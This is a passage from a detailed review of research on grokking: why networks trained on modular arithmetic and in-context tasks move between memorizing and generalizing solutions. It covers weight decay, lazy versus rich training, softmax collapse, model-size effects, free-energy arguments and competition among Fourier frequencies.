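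This makes semi-grokking the weakest of the four confirmations. The theory explains the usual sudden jump by assuming that no circuits lie between a fast, inefficient memorizing group and a slow, efficient generalizing group. The repeated plateaus also complicate this explanation, because networks close to D_crit seem to pass through a series of intermediate solutions.

Another difficulty is that the apparent critical size depends on where training starts. A network trained from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, while networks that had first generalized on the full dataset ended at about 70% when training continued on 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that D_crit is "an oversimplified concept". In a related experiment on small datasets, networks that started from generalizing weights always ended with a lower training loss than those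 that started from random weights. So even if efficiency determines which solution has the lowest loss, training may not reach that solution.

Thresholds in the amount of data also appear in much smaller networks. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports a threshold in models with about 12,000 parameters and describes the critical dataset size as the threshold's "mechanistic counterpart". A threshold alone is only weak support, though, because it could also appear if smaller datasets have too few examples to determine the rule.

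### Grokking without weight decay

The main objection to the efficiency theory is that it relies on weight decay, but Power and colleagues' best-known run grokked without any. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent has another, weaker tendency toward efficient circuits and that weight decay adds to it. This would explain why grokking usually takes longer without decay, but it was a conjecture when they proposed it.

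In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network grokked while its parameter norm increased. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same combination on modular arithmetic and concludes that generalizing solutions need not have lower norms.

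These experiments show that grokking does not require the total norm to fall, but not that the generalizing circuit is less efficient. Without weight decay, nothing steadily removes the random initial weights, so the total norm includes much that belongs to neither circuit. With cross-entropy loss, the norm can also rise because the logits keep growing. Kumar and colleagues avoided this second problem by training on squared error, which gives the outputs fixed targets, but their measurement still included the initial weights. A fair test would compare the norms of separate circuits at equal logits, as Varma and colleagues did.

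#### From fixed features to learned ones

Kumar and colleagues explain the delay by two regimes of training. In the lazy regime, the network fits its data with very small changes to its weights. Its output f for an input x is then approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀),

where w₀ stands for the starting weights, w for the current weights, and ∇f for the rate at which the output changes with each weight. These rates act as fixed features that the random starting weights determine. Training only decides how to combine them. In the rich regime, the weights move far enough to change the features themselves.

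In their main example, a network learns the square of one combination of n inputs. This takes on the order of n² examples with fixed features, but can take on the order of n with learned features. With a number of examples between these, the network can fit them in the lazy regime but generalizes only after it has learned new features.

If this account is right, making a network lazier should lengthen the delay. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant makes it lazier, because smaller changes to the weights are then enough to fit the data. Kumar and colleagues found that a larger constant lengthened the delay and a small enough one removed it, both on handwritten digits and in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. In the transformer, raising weight decay from 1 to 5 also removed the delay, and raising the constant from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back.

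Kumar and colleagues accept that networks have a memorizing solution and a slower generalizing one, but reject Varma and colleagues' claim that efficiency drives the change from one to the other. The two theories are still compatible on speed. Varma and colleagues left open why the generalizing circuit develops more slowly, and Kumar and colleagues' theory offers a reason, since a circuit that needs new features will develop more slowly than one that combines existing features. However, the transformer with weight decay still grokked even though its loss departed from the linear approximation early in training. Kumar and colleagues therefore conclude that the transition from lazy to rich training is sufficient for delayed generalization but not necessary.

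#### A mathematical link to efficiency

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, connect the two accounts. They analyse networks with large starting weights and a little weight decay. Suppose the starting weights are s times their normal size and α is again the strength of decay. Early on, the weights mostly keep their direction and shrink in proportion to s·e^(−αt), where t is training time. While they are large, a slight change of direction is enough to fit the data, so the network stays in the lazy regime. This stops being true when s·e^(−αt) falls to about 1, which happens at

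t ≈ (log s)/α.

Lyu and colleagues prove that the network leaves the lazy regime abruptly around this time. Halving the weight decay doubles how long this takes. Training then moves toward a solution with the smallest parameter norm that keeps a margin of at least 1 on every training example.

Varma and colleagues would call a solution with the smallest norm for a given margin the most efficient one. The proof therefore extends the efficiency theory and makes part of it precise. It covers only networks whose output is a smooth function of their weights and scales as a fixed power of them, which excludes most networks used in practice. For classification, it guarantees only a point that satisfies the necessary conditions for a minimum, which may not be the minimum itself. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) similarly describes training as first fitting the data quickly, then slowly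 reducing the norm while still fitting the data.

Lyu and colleagues also show that the most efficient solution can generalize poorly. They built a task with 32 training points on which the early, lazy solution reached 100% test accuracy. With further training, test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, which they call "misgrokking". Weight decay favours a low norm whether or not the resulting circuit works on new examples, so it helps generalization only when the general rule is also the efficient solution.

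The paper also bears on Varma and colleagues' conjecture about training without decay. Earlier mathematical work had shown that, even without decay, gradient descent on cross-entropy gradually moves such networks toward large margins relative to their norm. Varma and colleagues had this kind of additional tendency in mind, but it can be extremely slow. Lyu and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition without decay, increasing the learning rate as the loss shrank. Test accuracy climbed from about 0% to 100% between times 10^100 and 10^10,000, where time is the sum of the learning rates. With weight decay, a similar network generalized after about 10 million steps. Lyu and colleagues used steps small enough to exclude noise and instability, so ordinary training may be faster. Still, the tendency toward large margins cannot easily explain, by itself, a run that groks within a million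 steps.

#### Slingshots

Training instability is one possible source of the missing speed. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak and Littwin (2022) found that adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight, can alternate between stable and unstable periods very late in training. Meanwhile, the norm of the last layer's weights rises and levels off in cycles. They also found that, without explicit regularization, grokking occurred almost exclusively at the start of these "slingshots".

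Slingshots cannot be the general cause of grokking, because most of Varma and colleagues' runs had none and Kumar and colleagues produced grokking with plain gradient descent. Slingshots are better understood as one way a network without weight decay can leave a memorizing solution. This complements the efficiency theory, because a sudden disturbance can explain when a network starts to change but not why it ends up with a general rule.

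#### When rounding stops training

Rounding may explain why some networks trained without weight decay never generalize. In exact arithmetic, the error on a correctly answered example shrinks but never reaches zero. But computers round numbers, and in the common 32-bit format, adding anything smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. So once the right answer's logit is about 16 above the others, the computer can round its probability to 1 and its gradient to zero. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues call this softmax collapse in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025).

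Prieto and colleagues found that after a network fits its training data, training on cross-entropy mostly enlarges its logits, which lowers the loss without changing any answers. Without weight decay, the logits grow until the gradients vanish. In networks trained on addition modulo 113, generalization stopped when this collapse began. It began earlier with less training data, and with the smallest training set it began before test accuracy had improved at all. This pattern would fit two results that otherwise look inconsistent. Power and colleagues saw grokking without weight decay when training on half of an operation table, while Nanda and colleagues did not when training on 30%.

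Prieto and colleagues then replaced the exponential function in softmax with one that grows much more slowly, a change they call StableMax. With 40% of the pairs for training and no regularization, a network that had stayed at chance now grokked while its norm rose substantially. They conclude that grokking requires neither weight decay nor a falling norm.

StableMax prevents rounding errors, but it also makes the error shrink more slowly. If the right answer has a logit of 5 and the only wrong answer has a logit of −5, softmax gives the wrong answer a probability of about 0.005%, while StableMax gives it 2.7%. With StableMax, the error would therefore last much longer even with perfect precision, and one circuit's success would slow another less. Calculating softmax with 64-bit numbers is a cleaner test of the role of rounding. It delayed the collapse and let test accuracy rise further,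 but it did not produce grokking with the smallest training set. Rounding clearly stops some networks from generalizing, but the rapid shrinking of the error before rounding takes effect probably matters too.

These experiments conflict with the strongest version of the efficiency theory, in which weight decay has to move norm from one circuit to the other. They suggest that weight decay also preserves the error a slow circuit needs to grow, by limiting the logits. They do not explain why the remaining gradient builds a general rule, so a tendency toward efficient solutions may still play a part.

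Another 2026 experiment more directly separates the effect of weight movement from that of weight norm. In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a transformer's weights almost stopped moving once it had memorized its training data. When they detected this slowdown, they swapped the values of randomly chosen weights within each layer, about 1% of them at a time. Swapping doesn't change the norm, yet the network generalized much sooner. This result supports their view that the various theories of grokking are "not mutually exclusive". How long a network keeps a memorizing solution can depend on how freely its weights move, even if efficiency determines which solution it ends up with.

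Without weight decay, a network may not settle on the general rule. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks that grokked without weight decay and then, roughly ten million steps into training, stopped generalizing. The training data had not changed, whereas ungrokking requires a smaller dataset. The efficiency theory assumes weight decay, so it makes no prediction for this case. But the result is evidence against the simplest extension of the theory, in which gradient descent alone steadily favours the generalizing circuit.

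## How do model size, data and training time shift the balance?

Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking assumes that the generalizing circuit develops more slowly than the memorizing one, but this depends on the size of the network. In a small enough transformer, generalization can be faster than memorization, and accuracy on unseen examples then rises together with accuracy on the training examples. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured the speed of both processes and used the results to predict the model size at which grokking begins.

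### A race between two timescales

Song and Ye trained two-layer transformers on division modulo a prime number p, using half of all possible pairs as training data and ten random starts for each combination of prime and model size. They measured generalization time as the number of epochs a network needed to reach 99% accuracy on the other half. Memorization time is harder to measure because a network can fit the division problems by either memorizing the answers or learning the rule. So they trained the same networks on random data, which have no rule to learn, and counted the epochs until training accuracy reached 99%. They gave the random data the same amount of information as the division task, counting each division answer as if it were random.

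A model can be large enough to store its training set and still not grok. Song and Ye estimate that their transformers can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. For p = 107, the 5,671 training answers amount to about 38,000 bits, so storing them should take about 49,000 parameters. A network with 137,000 parameters had more than enough capacity, but in at least one of its ten runs it generalized without any delay because memorizing was too slow.

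The smallest models learned neither the training pairs nor the rule within the time allowed. Medium-sized models generalized immediately because memorizing would have taken longer. Larger models memorized first and generalized later.

The time needed to memorize depends mainly on how full the model is. If f is the information in the dataset divided by the model's estimated capacity, the measurements fit

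memorization time ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1f) epochs

for values of f between about 0.02 and 0.51. At f = 0.4 this gives about 1,000 epochs. Doubling the number of parameters halves f to 0.2 and cuts the time to about 110 epochs. The formula explains 93% of the variation in the logarithm of the measured times. But Song and Ye left out 1,076 runs that did not finish memorizing, so it probably underestimates the time for nearly full models.

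Generalization time also falls as models grow, but less steeply at first, so beyond some size memorization becomes faster. For ten primes between 97 and 139, Song and Ye compared this crossing point with the size of the smallest model that grokked in all ten runs. The two sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988 across the primes, but the smallest model that grokked was about 32% below the crossing point. The gap may arise because random data is harder to fit than division problems with the same amount of information, which would make the measured memorization times too long.

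To extrapolate to larger primes, Song and Ye refitted the memorization law on a narrower range of f, which gave 2.94 × e^(15.5f). Under this law, memorization takes at least 2.94 epochs, however large the model. The fitted generalization time has no such minimum because it is proportional to the number of parameters to the power −1.11. Very large models should therefore also generalize before they memorize, so only a limited range of sizes should grok. For p = 107, the two fitted times are equal at about 200,000 and 5 million parameters.

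A larger prime gives more training pairs. This slows memorization and, according to the fit, slightly speeds up generalization, so the range of model sizes that grok gets narrower. The range shrinks to nothing at p ≈ 168, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193. Above that, no model size should grok consistently, meaning in all ten runs. The networks would still learn division, but generalization would not reliably lag behind memorization.

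Song and Ye then trained networks on larger primes. At 193, 197 and 199, none of the model sizes they tried grokked in all ten runs. At 173, 181 and 191, five combinations of size and prime still did, so 168 is not an exact limit. The disappearance of grokking also depends on requiring it in all ten runs, since 30 of the 190 runs at p = 199 still generalized late, including seven of the ten at one model size.

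Many of these delays were short. When Song and Ye repeated 24 combinations of size and prime on different hardware, the shortest delay for each was between 0 and 16 epochs, whereas the delay in Nanda and colleagues' addition network lasted thousands of steps. The study is therefore better evidence about which process finishes first than about what makes a delay long. It also does not isolate the generalizing circuit, because a network may be memorizing some division answers while it learns the rule. The gap between the predicted and actual onset changed with the training settings, so exact predictions need new measurements for each setup.

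### Capacity and the amount of data

The speed of the two processes determines whether a network passes through a memorizing stage, but not whether it leaves that stage. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied when networks leave it in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*. They varied model size and dataset size together, using one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. To measure how many pairs of numbers a network could memorize, they assigned random answers to all the pairs. Wider networks could memorize more, as expected.

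Wider networks also needed less data to generalize. A network of width 64 came close to perfect validation accuracy with 3,000 training pairs, while one of width 32 needed 4,000. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a critical dataset size that falls as models grow. Together with memorization capacity, it gives four regimes:

| Size of the training set | Regime | Course of training |
|---|---|---|
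| Above capacity | Progression | The network memorizes some pairs, then starts to generalize, and training accuracy rises further |
| Within capacity, below critical size | Ungrokking | The network memorizes every pair and does not generalize |
| Within capacity, near critical size | Semi-grokking | Validation accuracy ends at a middling level |
| Within capacity, above critical size | Grokking | The network memorizes every pair and generalizes later |

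Huang and colleagues use "ungrokking" for networks that never generalized, not for the reversal that Varma and colleagues described.

In progression, the generalizing circuit grows for a different reason than in grokking. A network that cannot store all its training pairs still gets some wrong, and the error on those pairs keeps the gradient large. A general rule reduces this error. Huang and colleagues found that the parameter norm rose during progression but fell during grokking, so a shift to smaller weights does not explain progression.

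The four regimes can also account for double descent, in which test performance improves as models get larger, then worsens, then improves again. With 2,600 training pairs, very small networks generalized partly, those with widths between 24 and 40 had validation accuracy near zero, and wider ones recovered some accuracy. According to Huang and colleagues, the networks in the middle could store all the training pairs but were still too small for the general rule to be the more efficient solution. With 3,000 pairs the dip was shallower, and with 4,000 or 5,000 it disappeared. Huang and colleagues also predicted that a harder rule would deepen the dip. When they replaced a + b with (a + b)² and kept 3,000 training pairs, validation accuracy at width 24 did fall to zero.

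These experiments support the map of outcomes more strongly than the explanation behind it. Huang and colleagues judged generalization by validation accuracy and did not measure the two circuits separately, so a small network might have stayed at zero validation accuracy because its generalizing circuit was inefficient, or because that circuit needed more time. The map also does not account for Song and Ye's medium-sized models, which could have stored their training data but generalized at once. The amount of training data probably contributed to this difference. Song and Ye trained on half of all pairs, while Huang and colleagues in most cases used less than a third.

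Huang and colleagues also tested networks that had to memorize other data while learning addition, by mixing 3,000 addition problems with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction problems that had random answers. Validation accuracy on addition stayed near zero until the model was about 1,570 times larger than the one that learned addition alone. They suggest that abilities that seem to appear suddenly in large language models may have a similar cause, since pretraining also mixes general rules with facts that a model can only memorize.

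Their explanation is that a larger model has spare capacity for the general rule after storing the random answers. If spare capacity were the whole explanation, doubling the number of random answers should have noticeably raised the required model size, but it made little difference. In another experiment, the required size fell when the two tasks had separate parameters, so interference within shared weights may also matter. The larger models also had more layers, up to eight instead of one, so the factor of 1,570 reflects depth as well as width.

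### How much each setting matters

A broader sweep suggests that the amount of data affects the timing of generalization more than width does. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* covers 384 configurations of a simple network with two hidden layers, trained on modular addition or division. Of the 356 runs that finished without diverging, 297 reached 95% test accuracy within 150,000 steps. For these runs, the fitted time to generalization is proportional to

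width^(−0.27) × data^(−2.04) × learning rate^(−0.50) × weight decay^(−0.64),

where "data" is the fraction of all possible pairs in the training set. Doubling this fraction makes generalization about four times faster, while doubling the width makes it only about 1.2 times faster.

The formula explains 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the time. Adding terms for the task and for interactions between the settings raises this to 82%. One of these terms indicates that weight decay matters less when the network has more data. The exponent for width is the least certain because it comes from only three widths, with one random start per configuration. The formula describes the total time to generalization, not the delay after memorization, which was as short as 100 steps in some runs.

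Width has a very different effect in Song and Ye's transformers, where doubling it roughly quadruples the number of parameters and, according to their fitted law, makes generalization about 4.7 times faster. Many of their models were barely large enough for the task, which may be why extra size helped so much more. Neither exponent holds for grokking in general.

Manir and Rupa also tested networks of different depths. Four of five networks with two hidden layers grokked, but none of five with four layers did. Three of five grokked with eight layers, but these networks were also wider and had residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and make deep networks easier to train. All five networks with four layers grokked when they were twice as wide and trained with a higher learning rate and weaker weight decay. A network's size therefore affects the competition partly by changing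 how well the training settings suit the network.

### Loss against complexity

A different theory compares the solutions themselves and predicts how the preference between them should change as data accumulate. It treats training as if it were Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and revises these probabilities as examples arrive. A region of weight space can gain probability because its best solution fits the data well, or because a large volume of nearby weights fits almost as well.

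Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, makes this trade-off exact for large datasets. Let L be the lowest average cross-entropy loss in a region, and let n be the number of examples. A setting of the weights with average loss L has a probability proportional to e^(−nL) times its probability before any data arrived. A setting whose loss exceeds L by much more than 1/n therefore contributes very little to the region's total probability.

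The volume that counts consists of the weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the best. As this margin narrows, the volume shrinks roughly in proportion to (1/n)^λ. The exponent λ, called the local learning coefficient, is the theory's measure of complexity. It is large when small changes to the weights quickly spoil the solution. If a solution fixes every one of d parameters, λ is d/2, and parameters that can vary freely without affecting the loss lower it. The region's total probability is then roughly proportional to

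e^(−nL) × n^(−λ).

The negative logarithm of this expression is the free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The region of parameter space with the lowest free energy has the highest probability. Its loss term grows in proportion to the number of training examples, n, while its complexity term grows only with the logarithm of n. A simple but less accurate solution can therefore dominate when n is small and give way to a complex, more accurate one as n grows.

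Suppose that a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5, and a complex one has a loss of 0.08 and λ = 40. Their free energies are:

| Examples (n) | Simple solution | Complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 135 | 356 |
| 17,000 | 1,749 | 1,750 |
| 100,000 | 10,058 | 8,461 |

The free energies of the two solutions are equal when 0.02n = 35 log n, near n = 17,000. The more probable solution changes abruptly because the difference in free energy is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. About 300 examples before the crossing, the simple solution is some 200 times as probable as the complex one, and about 300 examples after it, the odds are reversed. The formula leaves out smaller terms, which can shift the crossing, especially when n is small.

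In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested the theory on a network small enough to calculate L and λ exactly. The network must compress six inputs into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. It represents inputs as directions in the plane, and in the best solutions these directions form a regular polygon. A pentagon represents only five of the six inputs, with a loss of 0.069 and λ = 7. A hexagon represents all six and has a lower loss, 0.048, but it fixes three more parameters, which raises λ to 8.5.

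The free energy formula predicts that probability should move from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues sampled weights from the Bayesian distribution for different dataset sizes and found that the change happened between 600 and 700 examples. This is good evidence that the formula works for Bayesian inference even on small datasets, but it does not show that gradient descent behaves the same way.

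### When the memorizing solution comes last

The best evidence for a similar trade-off in ordinary training comes from in-context learning tasks in which memorization appears late. In in-context learning, a network uses examples in its input to perform a task, without changing its weights.

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), every input sequence contains 16 pairs of x and y. Each x is a list of eight numbers, and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The eight weights, together called a "task", stay the same throughout a sequence. Carroll and colleagues drew a fixed set of tasks before training and then generated new sequences from them.

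A network can predict the next y well in two ways. It can use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the weightings from the pairs seen so far and works on any task. It can also memorize all the training tasks, though not the answers to individual examples, then compare those tasks with the pairs in the sequence and average the ones that fit. The second method is more accurate on the training tasks, so it can reach a lower training loss than ridge regression, but it performs poorly on new tasks.

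With up to 128 tasks, the trained transformers behaved as if they had memorized the tasks. With 362 or more, they behaved like ridge regression, and with 182 or 256 they fell in between. With 16 to 128 tasks, their loss on new tasks first fell toward that of ridge regression during training, then rose again as they specialized in the training tasks. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a comparable fading of in-context learning on image-label tasks.

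Carroll and colleagues use free energy to explain the two stages. Memorizing more tasks takes a more complex solution, and it brings less benefit because a long list of tasks resembles the full range of possible tasks. Both effects should delay the change from ridge regression to memorization, as they observed. They estimated λ for the fully trained networks. In networks that had memorized, λ rose with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression at about the point where the two-stage pattern began. Contrary to their expectation, λ stopped rising above 32 tasks, perhaps because those networks had memorized the tasks only approximately.

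Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which each symbol's probability depends only on the symbol before it. A network can retrieve the most similar chain from training or infer the probabilities from the current sequence alone. Either way, it can count single symbols or pairs of neighbouring symbols, which makes four algorithms. With a medium number of training chains, the network began with retrieval, switched to inference and slowly returned to retrieval.

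Park and colleagues matched the network's output almost perfectly with a weighted average of the four algorithms' predictions. They fitted the weights on familiar chains, then used them to predict how well the network would do on new chains, including the late decline. This match in behaviour does not prove that separate circuits carry out the algorithms. However, the researchers could also reconstruct the training chains' probabilities from the network's neurons after it returned to retrieval, but not while it relied on inference. This suggests that the network had stored the chains only in the retrieval phase.

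Wider networks favoured memorization in Park and colleagues' Markov chain experiments. A network four times wider needed 16 times as many different chains before the most general algorithm appeared. In Huang and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, however, wider networks generalized with less data. The two results are compatible because memorization is more useful on Markov chains. A network that remembers the training chains predicts them better than one that infers each chain afresh, and a wider network can store more of them. In modular addition, the general rule answers every training example correctly, so memorizing has no lasting advantage in accuracy.

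Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this trade-off into numerical predictions. They compared a memorizing predictor with a generalizing one on three tasks: regression, classification and guessing the mix of coloured balls in an urn. In simplified notation, their formula for the log-odds of memorization after N training steps is

γ × N^(1−s) × ΔL − ΔK.

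Here ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in training loss, and ΔK is the penalty for its greater complexity. The constant γ and the exponent s describe how quickly the network learns from data. Early in training, ΔK dominates and favours the generalizing predictor. The term with ΔL grows with every step and eventually exceeds ΔK, though each step adds less than the one before because s is between 0 and 1.

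Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each predictor's complexity from the compressed size of its code and data, which for the memorizing predictor include the list of tasks. They fitted only three numbers for each setup: γ, s and a third that sets how strongly the network penalizes complexity. The resulting mixture of the two predictors closely matched the networks' outputs, with an average R² of 0.97 on regression, where 1 is a perfect match. The fitted complexity penalty was smaller in wider networks, which agrees with Park and colleagues' finding that width favours memorization.

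The formula also predicts when a network will change from generalizing to memorizing. The log-odds are zero when

N = (ΔK / (γΔL))^(1/(1−s)).

If s were 0.5, the exponent would be 2, so doubling the ratio of ΔK to ΔL would make the change come four times later. More tasks raise ΔK and lower ΔL, so the delay should grow faster than the number of tasks. The urn experiments showed this pattern, although the two latest changes came later than predicted. The model closely fits predictions on the training tasks, but Wurgaft and colleagues had not yet extended it to new tasks.

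### Where gradient descent departs from the Bayesian prediction

These results seem to conflict with grokking. On the in-context tasks, networks learn a simple, general solution before a complex, memorizing one, but in grokking they memorize first and reach the simple solution later.

The conflict arises partly because the two kinds of experiment supply data differently. The in-context experiments generate new sequences at every step, so the number of examples n grows with training time. In a grokking experiment, the network trains repeatedly on the same examples, so n stays fixed. Free energy alone then cannot explain why the preferred solution would change during training.

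The free energy formula also does not predict that memorization should come first. When both solutions fit the training data almost perfectly, their losses are nearly equal, so the comparison depends mainly on λ log n. The simpler solution, with the smaller λ, then has the lower free energy at any dataset size. If the general rule is the simpler solution, Bayesian inference would favour it from the start. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their trade-off does not cover changes that reduce complexity, but they note that smaller terms missing from the formula could allow such changes.

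Taking learning speed into account resolves much of the conflict. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) propose that the learning coefficient ranks the solutions that fit the data, while optimization determines when a network moves between them. In their account, developed for a simple class of networks, grokking is a move from a memorizing solution with a higher coefficient to a generalizing solution with a lower one. Song and Ye's measurements fit this view, because the order in which a network found the two solutions changed with its size on the same task.

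Gradient descent also departs from the Bayesian prediction because it can only follow a path through weight space, whereas Bayesian inference compares all regions at once. Chen and colleagues saw this effect when they trained their polygon network on 1,000 examples. That was enough data to make the hexagon more probable than the pentagon, but they never saw gradient descent move from the pentagon to the hexagon. They suggest that such moves may be possible but rare.

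They still suspect that the two processes are connected. Their "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis" is that whenever training moves from one solution to another, Bayesian inference makes the same move at some dataset size. The reverse need not hold, so Bayesian inference can favour a change that never happens in training. Most of the changes they observed fitted the hypothesis, but the analysis was inconclusive for two of them.

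Grokking networks can also get stuck after memorizing their training data. Chan and colleagues cite earlier work that found generalizing solutions occupy much more of weight space than memorizing ones, so weights picked at random from those that fit the training data would probably generalize. But this difference in size has little effect while the weights barely move, as happened at that stage in Chan and colleagues' experiments.

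The in-context experiments leave a similar problem open. Free energy implies that memorization should eventually replace ridge regression however many tasks there are, because remembering the tasks gives a slightly lower loss. Yet with 362 or more tasks, Carroll and colleagues' networks never switched from ridge regression to memorization. The researchers considered several causes, including too little training, too little capacity and a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference, but could not settle on one. Wurgaft and colleagues' results make too little training more plausible. In their urn task, networks drifted slowly toward memorization even with many tasks, and their formula allows the change to take arbitrarily long as ΔL approaches zero.

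## How does a network choose among circuits that all generalize?

Efficiency can explain why a general rule displaces a list of stored answers, but not why one version of the rule displaces another that works equally well. Addition modulo a prime number p is an example, because the rotation circuit can arrange the numbers around a circle at any frequency k. With p = 59 there are 29 different circles, because k and 59 − k give the same one. Most of them disappear during training, even though none suits the task better than the rest, since renumbering the inputs turns any circle into any other.

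### A head start raises the odds

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on this task with strong weight decay. Each number had an embedding, a list of 128 adjustable values that started random. Two hidden layers of 100 neurons computed the answer from the embeddings of a and b. The researchers split the embeddings into frequencies and measured the strength of each, which they call its signal. All the frequencies started with roughly similar signals, but by the end of training three to five had a strong signal and the others had fallen almost to zero.

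The strongest frequencies at the start did not always survive, so Ding and colleagues measured survival rates over many runs. They took ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the other starting weights and the choice of training examples. A frequency's survival rate correlated with its initial signal at 0.85. Because this correlation is based on averages over many runs, it overstates how well the initial signal predicts which frequencies survive in any single run.

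They then strengthened or weakened one frequency in the starting embedding and trained the network as before. The frequency almost always survived when its signal was far above the average of the others, and rarely survived when it was far below. This is the best evidence in the paper because it shows that initial strength affects survival, rather than just correlating with it. In a more extreme test, they gave two random frequencies a strong signal and reduced all the others almost to nothing. The stronger of the two always survived, but some networks also revived a frequency that had started near zero.

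Ding and colleagues also measured how each signal changed over the first few steps, counting the effects of both the gradient and weight decay. Signals generally shrank, and those that shrank less were more likely to survive. A linear classifier separated survivors from losers with 83.8% accuracy. But if four of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that every frequency will disappear is right 86% of the time, so the classifier adds little to the other tests unless its data contained similar numbers of survivors and losers.

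### How a small lead grows

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked out why a small lead can be decisive. They studied networks with one hidden layer, in which each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies. Let α be the strength of one frequency in a neuron's input weights and β its strength in the output weights. Let D be the mismatch between the positions of the two waves. While the weights are small,

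dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D.

A frequency with larger α and β therefore grows faster. A small mismatch also speeds up growth, because cos D is then close to 1. Training reduces the mismatch, and does so faster when the weights are larger.

Suppose that two frequencies in the same neuron have no mismatch and that α and β keep a fixed ratio. Each frequency then grows at a rate proportional to the square of its strength. If one starts 20% stronger than the other, it is three times as strong once it has grown tenfold, and 21 times as strong once it has grown a hundredfold.

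He and colleagues proved that when all frequencies in a neuron start equally strong, the one with the smallest mismatch comes to dominate. The proof requires very small starting weights, neurons that square their input, and training on the full addition table. In these equations the frequencies don't affect one another, so at this early stage each grows at its own rate and no circuit slows another. Interference can begin only later, when the outputs are large enough to reduce the shared error. With a limited training set, the dominant frequency in each neuron kept growing while weight decay removed the weaker ones, and test loss dropped.

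The result does not extend to every neuron. In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, Memana (2026) analysed a single neuron of the common ReLU type, which outputs zero whenever its input is negative. From some starting weights, which random initialization produces with nonzero probability, the neuron permanently stops activating, with its strength divided equally among all frequencies. From others, it stays active but memorizes one entry of the addition table.

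The proof also doesn't cover Ding and colleagues' networks, because they began with large weights and most of their signals initially shrank. Initial strength matters in both studies, but the same equations may not explain both results.

### Why one frequency is not enough

A single frequency gives some wrong answers nearly the same logit as the right one, as in the earlier example of 100 + 30. With p = 59, the right answer's logit would have to be about 880 to exceed every other logit by 5, and weight decay discourages the large weights this would require.

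Ding and colleagues found that a trained network could not do the task when they kept only one of its circles. With two circles the loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero. They also tried to force networks to learn with fewer circles. When they started training with only the frequency that had ended up strongest in an earlier run, the network rebuilt others and finished with four circles. No network in their experiments settled on a single circle.

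McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, did find networks with a single frequency, but only rarely and at the edge of the training settings they searched. They also proved how many frequencies are enough for a good margin. Suppose a network adds up m cosines with randomly chosen frequencies, and n is the modulus. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm if

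m > (2 log n − 2 log(2 − 2ρ)) / (log(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 59, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 3.3, so four frequencies are enough. Doubling the modulus raises it by only about 0.6. In their trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

The surviving frequencies therefore help one another, even though they draw on the same limited weight norm. Ding and colleagues tried to capture both effects in equations. They began with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey, but the terms for pairs of frequencies led to overfitting, and errors built up when they used the equations to reconstruct a run. A simpler linear system worked better:

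dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the signal of frequency i. A positive aᵢⱼ means that a stronger frequency j goes with faster growth of i, and a negative one means slower growth or faster decline. The system closely reproduced the first 1,000 steps of training, after which weight decay accounted for most of the change. But with 29 frequencies, it has 870 adjustable numbers. A version with most of them set to zero still followed the signals reasonably well and contained both helpful and harmful pairings. The equations compactly describe runs that have already happened, so a fitted coefficient doesn't prove that one circle acts on another. Changing a single circle partway through training would be a better test.

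### Spare capacity and extra copies

When Ding and colleagues widened the embedding from 16 to 128 values per number, more circles survived on average. Stronger weight decay left fewer circles. Without weight decay, all the frequencies survived and the network failed to generalize.

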